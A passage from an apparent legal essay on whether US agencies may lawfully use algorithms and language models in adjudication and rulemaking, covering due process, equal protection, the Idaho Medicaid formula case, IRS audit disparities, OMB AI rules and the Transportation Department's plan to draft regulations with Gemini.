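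The delay protects individuals better than the expert review does. Experts can find a flaw that affects many people, but they are unlikely to notice that one claimant's file contains a stranger's wages. The claimant would notice if the agency showed her the file and told her what counted against her. In *Mathews*, the agency did roughly this before it stopped paying. It told recipients its tentative conclusion and reasons, summarised the evidence, opened the file to their representatives and invited a reply. The Court relied on those steps when it approved a process with no advance hearing, so a low error rate alone would not put an algorithm in the same position.

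Danielle Citron had attacked the balancing test itself nine years before *Regulating by Robot*. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron was concerned largely with programs into which people had coded legal rules, such as state systems for food stamps and Medicaid. Programmers often changed the rules by accident as they translated them. Systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. An expert witness could challenge that presumption, but deciphering a whole system is expensive and one claimant's benefit is small. Citron therefore expected Mathews balancing to deny the expert, even where the expert's discovery would correct a great many other decisions. Citron's remedy was continuing quality control of the systems, to replace some of what hearings could no longer do. (Citron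 and Ryan Calo later widened the criticism to agencies' legitimacy in *The Automated Administrative State*.)

The Court said in *Mathews* that due process rules should reflect the risk of error across cases in general, so a judge could count everyone the expert would help. A class action makes that easier because one investigation serves all the claimants.

### A benefits formula in court

*K.W. v. Armstrong* was a class action of this kind. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for home and community care for adults with developmental disabilities, about 3,600 of whom took part. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and software turned the answers into a yearly budget. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments. Although the formula used arithmetic rather than machine learning,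 the state at first called it a trade secret, according to the *K.W. v. Armstrong* page of the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), by Judge B. Lynn Winmill, describes how the state built the formula. The state began with 3,512 records, but errors and gaps left only 733 that its software could use. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them. The state had never checked how many budgets were too small. It knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. Earlier, 62% of budgets had gone up after reconsideration, a human review that the state then abolished. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. The judge answered that this could be true even if hundreds of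 people had too little, the same problem with averages as in the invented example.

The court struck down the formula, holding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told the ACLU that the judge had also ordered regular testing and updating and the use of good data. The parties settled in 2016, but Idaho did not produce a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. In November 2025, the ACLU of Idaho still listed no new system in operation.

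This outcome partly supports Coglianese and Lehr, who made due process depend on how well a system works and whether the agency has validated it. An earlier ruling in the same case is harder to reconcile with their argument. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts, because the state's notices did not explain why a person's budget had fallen. Idaho could fix the notices by listing the additions and subtractions behind each budget, but an agency that used a random forest with hundreds of variables would have no such steps to list.

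The case also supports Citron's point about cost. The judge awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in interim legal fees for four years of work, which included investigating the formula.

### Testing the machine against officials

Idaho looked at complaints, from which it could not determine how many budgets were wrong. To measure such errors, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that an agency adopting an AI tool reserve a random set of cases for officials to decide without it, then compare the results. For instance, the Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, its software for flagging errors in draft disability decisions, in randomly chosen cases.

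In the invented example, a random 5% of recipients would include about 38 people whom the algorithm would flag. Careful officials would find about 15 of them eligible, so the agency would learn that roughly 40% of its terminations were wrong. With the delay that Coglianese and Lehr recommend, the agency would learn only about people who asked for a hearing.

Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses. Officials who have worked with a tool may learn to look only for the problems it flags. They may also work unusually hard or unusually little, depending on whether they want the tool to succeed. Agencies have little incentive to look for their own failures, so Congress, the president or the courts might have to require the tests. The comparison also treats human decisions as the standard, although officials make mistakes. This matters less for due process, because Mathews balancing compares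 one procedure with another and does not require perfection.

In a footnote, Engstrom and Ho criticize *Regulating by Robot* for relying mostly on potential uses and not isolating existing ones. This criticism matters most here because, if the lawfulness of automated adjudication depends on error rates, Coglianese and Lehr needed error rates from working systems to support their argument, and they had none.

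### When is race as an input a racial classification?

Coglianese and Lehr explain why the most accurate model may be one that takes account of race or sex. Suppose a minority group is small and its circumstances differ from the majority's. An algorithm without data on group membership will mostly fit the majority and make more mistakes about the minority. If it has that data, it can learn a different rule for each group.

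The Fifth Amendment requires federal agencies to respect equal protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), unequal results alone have not violated it, and a challenger has to show a purpose to discriminate. Challengers usually do this by pointing to a suspect classification, meaning that the government sorts people by a protected trait such as race. Courts then apply heightened scrutiny, which requires the government to have a strong justification.

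Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm can consider race without classifying people by it. In the cases where courts had found a classification, race consistently helped one group and hurt another. The University of Michigan, for example, gave 20 points to undergraduate applicants from underrepresented minorities. In a learning algorithm, race interacts with many other variables, so it might raise one Black applicant's score and lower another's. They conclude that this is not the "categorically different treatment" that makes a classification suspect. They admit that the Supreme Court has never clearly defined what counts as a classification, and that some judges may instinctively disagree. The legal scholar Sonja Starr, whom they cite, had already interpreted the Court's decisions as applying heightened scrutiny to the mere consideration of race.

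The problem with their argument is that the right to equal protection belongs to individuals. If a Black applicant would have won with a different entry in the race field, she lost because of her race, even if another Black applicant gained. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a prison system that assigned cellmates by race. Coglianese and Lehr distinguish the case because the prisons treated all members of a race alike. But the Court reasoned more broadly that racial classifications call for close scrutiny even when they burden the races equally, as this policy arguably did.

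*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) weakens the argument further. The Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered race as one factor among many. The Court reasoned that race may never count against anyone, and that because admissions are zero-sum, favouring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. Coglianese and Lehr could still distinguish an algorithm whose use of race varies from person to person, since Harvard's preference worked in a consistent direction. But such an algorithm would still count race against some people, and an agency with a fixed number of audits or licences also faces a zero-sum choice.

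Coglianese and Lehr's fallback argument was that an agency might survive strict scrutiny by citing an interest such as public health or market stability. In the Harvard case, the Court said that outside higher education its precedents had recognised only two interests strong enough to justify race-based action: remedying specific, identified discrimination that had broken the law, and avoiding imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. An agency seeking better forecasts of tax fraud could not rely on either.

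Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), which predates that decision, offers a more cautious defence. Kim argues that designers can take race into account in many ways, and that courts should first ask whether a particular way discriminates at all. An agency might test its system for racial disparities, or collect better data about a group whose outcomes the system predicts poorly. Neither step requires the agency to score anyone differently because of race. Those uses look safer after 2023 than the one Coglianese and Lehr defended, in which the algorithm uses each person's race to make its prediction.

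### Intent, and a race-blind system with unequal results

Without a suspect classification, a challenger could still try to prove discriminatory intent from the circumstances, but Coglianese and Lehr think this would almost surely fail. In their view, adding a race variable reveals little about what officials wanted, because nobody can know in advance whether it will widen or narrow the gap between groups. Even if an official ran the algorithm with and without race and picked the version with the wider gap, they doubt that a court could infer intent, since results on test data may not recur in practice. An agency that leaves a gap alone may be protecting accuracy, and correcting the gap might itself be unlawful treatment by race.

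The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though its selection process did not use race, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The Stanford-led team examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year, and nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Because the IRS does not record race, the team estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, calculated a range for the true disparity, and checked its assumptions against self-reported race for some of the taxpayers.

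Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, for which audit selection is largely automated. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting these claimants. Black claimants faced more audits than others when the simulation selected for overclaimed refundable credits, which is the IRS's published aim for its main programme of such audits, but fewer when it selected for total underreported tax. The largest underreported sums came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Selecting for total underreported tax would have found more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more. The design of the prediction model also seemed to add to the gap.

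Coglianese and Lehr concentrate on whether race is among the inputs, but in this case much of the disparity came from the objective function, which people chose. The disparity is probably constitutional under *Washington v. Davis*, since nothing in the study suggests that the IRS chose its objective because of race. Audit selection is also an enforcement choice, and Coglianese and Lehr's table lists such choices among the uses that raise little legal doubt.

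"Regulating by Robot" analyzes discrimination under the Constitution but not under the civil rights statutes, some of which require more. In Idaho, 16 plaintiffs also claimed that the budget cuts could force them into institutions. They relied on *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), which interprets the Americans with Disabilities Act. An agency could satisfy every step of the paper's equal protection argument and still lose such a claim.

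### Is the black box opaque or not?

The argument about intent depends heavily on opacity. Coglianese and Lehr write that an algorithm's black-box nature "prevents anyone from determining the effects" of a protected variable on disparities, even after the agency has started using the algorithm. But they also write, when discussing transparency, that machine learning "can be understood and explained".

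Coglianese and Lehr reconcile the two by distinguishing mathematical from intuitive knowledge. Analysts can describe mathematically how an algorithm optimises its objective function, even though they lack an intuitive account of its outputs. This distinction explains why an agency might be unable to tell a pilot why the algorithm refused her a licence, but not why the agency couldn't learn whether a race variable widens the gap between groups. The agency can test that without an intuitive account, by training the model with and without the variable and counting how many people in each group it flags.

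Coglianese and Lehr object that many algorithms involve chance, so two runs may differ for that reason alone. But the agency can run each version many times and compare the averages. They concede in a footnote that, with a large data set and little noise, a significant difference might be due to the variable. The agency could also change the race entry in every file, hold everything else fixed, and count how many outcomes change. This would show whether race had a uniform effect, which Coglianese and Lehr say is impossible to determine.

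They also object that test data may not resemble the real world. The IRS, for example, might train a model only on returns it had already chosen to audit. The random audits Elzayn and colleagues used largely avoid that problem, although taxpayers' behaviour can still change from year to year.

In their due process argument, however, Coglianese and Lehr rely on test data, saying that error rates from a test can carry over to real cases if the two populations are similar enough. If officials can use test data to show a court that a system is accurate, they can also use it to learn whether the system treats groups unequally. Officials who found unequal treatment and used the system anyway would not necessarily have broken the law. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a challenger must show that they acted because of the effect on the group, and not merely in spite of it. But the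 agency would then win because motive is hard to prove, and it could not claim that the effect was unknowable.

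## How was the argument received, and does it fit the AI that agencies use now?

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron cite "Regulating by Robot" for two different purposes in *The Automated Administrative State*. In an early footnote, they cite its survey of agency practice to support the statement that the IRS, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Postal Service use machines in their work, without taking a position on its legal argument. Fifteen pages later, they attack that argument. Engstrom and Ho had complained that Coglianese and Lehr relied on potential uses instead of real ones, but Calo and Citron think that Coglianese and Lehr asked the wrong question.

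### Does an automated agency still deserve its power?

Calo and Citron start from the usual reason courts let Congress give power to agencies, which is that an agency can master one field, keep up as it changes and use its judgement in unusual cases. A few hundred legislators can't do this for every field. Courts defer to agencies for much the same reasons. But an agency that relies on a system it neither understands nor controls gives up those advantages. It might still satisfy every doctrine that Coglianese and Lehr discuss, yet Congress would have lost its reason for delegating to it. Calo and Citron think Coglianese and Lehr mistake the nondelegation test for "the reasons behind it". In a footnote, Calo and Citron ask why a Congress that favoured automation would not hire the software companies itself.

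Coglianese and Lehr could answer that somebody has to choose the objective function, test the system and decide when to switch it off. That answer works only if the agency employs people who can do those things, and Calo and Citron present evidence that agencies often don't.

Their main example is Arkansas, where nurses decided until 2016 how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient would get. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted recipients into tiers. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the recipients were worse off, and nobody could move recipients to another tier when their needs changed. In court, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed errors the plaintiffs found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court found that the agency had likely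 also failed to give proper notice of the change.

Most of these failures happened in state programmes, and Calo and Citron acknowledge that applying the lesson to federal agencies is somewhat speculative. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, also points out that many of the notorious benefit systems did not use machine learning. They followed fixed if-then rules that a person could print out and piece together without programming experience. Arkansas's system is therefore a poor test of the carefully validated machine learning that Coglianese and Lehr had in mind. It is still some evidence against their argument, because officials who can't supervise a simpler system are unlikely to do better with a random forest.

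Rather than ban the technology, Calo and Citron would have agencies adopt tools that strengthen the case for having agencies, for instance by helping officials model a problem when they plan. The OSHA simulation might qualify if officials studied its results and then chose the rule themselves.

Coglianese (2021) argued nearly the opposite in the same year, in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*. Administrative law tries to keep agencies expert and democratically accountable, and Coglianese argued that responsible automation could do both better than the present system. The example of expertise is an algorithm that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict which veterans are at higher risk of suicide and need more urgent care. One of the department's psychiatrists said that trained medical experts are "no good at it".

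The accountability argument is that thousands of officials run a national programme, each with some room to shirk or depart from the policy, while an algorithm applies the same instructions everywhere. Coglianese also thought automation might create demand for clearer statutes, because an algorithm needs a goal in mathematical form. That is possible, but an agency can also write the goal itself and leave the statute as vague as before.

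Coglianese thinks an agency becomes more expert when its decisions become more accurate, while Calo and Citron think expertise belongs to officials who understand a problem and can adapt when the usual answer is wrong. The suicide model can satisfy both views because it flags patients who then receive care from people. A system that was accurate on average in refusing pilot licences, but for reasons no official could give, would satisfy only Coglianese's view. Evidence about whether agencies catch and correct their systems' mistakes would help resolve this disagreement, which better accuracy figures won't settle.

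Coglianese conceded that an automated state might lack empathy, and he wanted people to keep some opportunity to speak to a human being and have their predicament acknowledged. He returned to the theme in "Law and Empathy in the Automated State", a 2023 chapter in a Cambridge University Press book.

### From whether agencies may automate to when they should

By then Coglianese had also turned to the more practical question of how officials should decide whether to automate a task. "A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning" (2020) was a report on that question for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure and recommends improvements. Coglianese and Alicia Lai developed the idea in "Algorithm vs. Algorithm" (2022). They argued that human decision-making is also a kind of algorithm, and a faulty one, subject to fatigue,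 prejudice and groupthink. They concluded that an agency should ask whether a task meets the preconditions for machine learning, such as a clear goal and suitable data, and then whether the machine would demonstrably improve on the people who do the task now.

This position is more demanding than the one in "Regulating by Robot", because a lawful system could still fail the comparison with existing staff. The position also addresses part of Calo and Citron's complaint, since an agency has to understand its own performance before it can make the comparison.

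ACUS had commissioned another report, "Government by Algorithm" (2020), from Engstrom, Ho, Catherine Sharkey and Cuéllar. Calo and Citron quote its finding that 64 agencies, or 45% of those the team canvassed, were planning, piloting or using AI or machine learning. Coglianese and Lehr had no such count in 2017. In December 2020 ACUS drew on both reports for its statement "Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence", which lists issues for agencies to consider, including transparency, bias, technical capacity and how much authority to leave with people. ACUS did not rule on whether automated rulemaking is lawful, so its statement does not endorse the 2017 argument. In 2023 it adopted a recommendation on using algorithmic tools to review existing rules, a subject that became much more pressing in 2025.

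Engstrom doubts that legislators will do much more than this. One obstacle is defining what to regulate. A New York City task force on automated decisions spent weeks trying to decide whether its remit covered Excel. A narrow definition misses crude tools that can do great damage, while a broad one covers almost everything a government does. The other obstacle is that automation can reduce error as well as cause it. Some Social Security adjudicators grant disability benefits 10% of the time and others 90%, so software that checks their draft decisions may well make the system fairer. Engstrom expects accountability to be "litigated, not legislated", with judges adapting ordinary administrative law case by case.

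Coglianese and Lehr also trusted ordinary administrative law, but they saw courts' deference to agencies as a reason for optimism. Engstrom describes the same deference as a set of gaps, some of which lawmakers and judges left on purpose, such as the one for enforcement choices. Engstrom proposes starting with research into how agencies build and supervise their tools, arguing that judges can't adapt the law sensibly without it.

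### The executive branch's own rules

The main government-wide policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it and monitor it afterwards. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review an impact assessment. People affected by its decisions must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system, unless it is a small pilot or the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

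OMB's definition closes a gap in Coglianese and Lehr's table of supportive and determinative uses. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency cannot exempt a use by having an official sign off on the decision. But the rules bind only agencies. OMB states that they create no rights for the public, so someone who lost a benefit could not sue merely because the agency had skipped the tests.

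Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. The Department of Energy had relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five departments, including Health and Human Services and Transportation, had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop.

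Separate rules also apply to agency contracts for language models. Under OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies had until March 11, 2026 to adopt policies that make vendors comply with those principles. Employees must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

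### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini, a language model. ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six employees. More than 100 staff had watched a demonstration in December, and one of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. According to another, the preamble of a rule, where the agency explains itself, was mostly "word salad" anyway. Notes of a later meeting record the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, saying that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough".

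There is strong evidence that the plan exists, but less evidence of how far the department has carried it out. One employee who had been briefed told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider effort. Two technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one described such claims as marketing.

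The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk ran until May 2025, planned to use AI on a larger scale. News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*, an archived copy of a Guardian story, describes internal slides that the Washington Post obtained. A "Deregulation Decision Tool" would go through 200,000 regulations and pick out those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to eliminate 100,000 regulations after some staff feedback. According to the slides, the tool made "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the housing department and wrote all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These are DOGE's own figures from a presentation promoting the tool, and they don't show how many of the "decisions" took legal effect. A White House spokesperson confirmed only that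 the administration was exploring "all options" for cutting rules, according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

Agencies also use AI to analyze public comments on their proposals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative tool that classifies whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and the Department of Transportation sorts comments with AI agents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes both uses. Former federal officials warn in the report that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology.

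### A machine without the agency's goal

Unlike the algorithm Coglianese and Lehr describe, a language model can run without an objective function from the agency. Its maker trains it to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and neither goal concerns aviation safety. At the Transportation demonstration, the presenter typed in a few keywords on a topic an audience member had suggested, and Gemini produced a draft. So the argument that an algorithm always comes with a precise goal does not apply to language models. Officials may have a precise goal, but the software does not require them to state it.

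Their argument that an algorithm has no self-interest is also weaker here, because it depended on authorised officials setting the objective. The vendor now makes most of the choices that shape how the model writes and what counts as a good answer. OMB's contract terms suggest that the government, too, worries about what vendors build into their models.

Coglianese and Lehr thought an agency could justify a black box by showing that it worked, and agencies can still do that for some of the new uses. Officials could read a random sample of comments themselves and count how often the CDC's tool disagreed with them, much as Engstrom and Ho proposed for individual cases. But nobody has a set of correct aviation rules to score a draft against. Reviewers can check the draft's citations and arithmetic, but they can't give a court an error rate for the judgements in it.

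DOGE's tool involves both a legal question and a policy choice. Lawyers can check whether a statute requires a given rule, although after *Loper Bright* a court would decide that for itself. But Congress permits many rules that it does not require. Even if the tool correctly identifies a rule that an agency may repeal, the agency must still decide whether to repeal it and, under *State Farm*, explain why. Officials who repealed rules just because the tool listed them would not have made that policy choice.

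The argument about human control holds up better, and may even be stronger than it was for the systems Coglianese and Lehr imagined. Unlike a trading rule that changes every second, a draft regulation has to pass through legal review, White House review and usually a public comment period, and officials can reject or rewrite it at any stage. An agency head who uses Gemini therefore has a good answer to the charge of giving away her authority, as long as somebody reads the drafts properly. But the Transportation Department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and ProPublica found that it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

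### Whose reasons are they?

Throughout their discussion of reasons, Coglianese and Lehr assume that people will write the explanation of a rule, a task they had judged in footnote 108 to be beyond software. They thought a machine might choose the rule and officials would have to justify it. With language models, officials can instead choose the rule themselves and have the machine write the justification.

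That does not necessarily make the justification improper. Agency heads have always signed explanations that their staff wrote, so a reason can belong to an agency no matter who wrote it down. But the agency must have acted for that reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the secretary had made up his mind first and that the stated reason was contrived.

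A language model makes it easy to do something similar without intending to deceive. The draft that Gemini produced at the demonstration resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation it was supposed to explain. If officials have already decided what they want and why, and use the model only to write that up, the reasons are theirs. An official who finds a new argument in a generated draft, checks it against the evidence and is persuaded can fairly claim it too, as with an argument in a subordinate's memo. But if officials enter a topic and approve whatever sounds plausible, the preamble will describe a weighing of evidence that nobody carried out. A staff lawyer's memo at least comes from someone who had to think about the problem and can answer questions about it.

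Courts may seldom learn which of these happened. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, raises this problem in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies do not say which rules they drafted with AI, and readers can't reliably detect generated text. Courts also apply a "presumption of regularity", which means they assume officials did their work properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in Dooling's view AI "undermines it completely". Engstrom's prediction that litigation will hold agencies to account therefore looks less secure, because people can't challenge an agency's use of AI if they don't know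 about it.

Prompts and early drafts would be the best evidence, but agencies may not have to keep them. The National Archives advised in August 2026 that an agency's use of AI does not automatically create federal records (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Without them, a challenger would have to work from the published rule and look for ordinary defects, such as a source that doesn't exist or an important objection that the agency never answered. If the rule had no such defects, a court would probably uphold it without asking whether a person or an AI wrote it.
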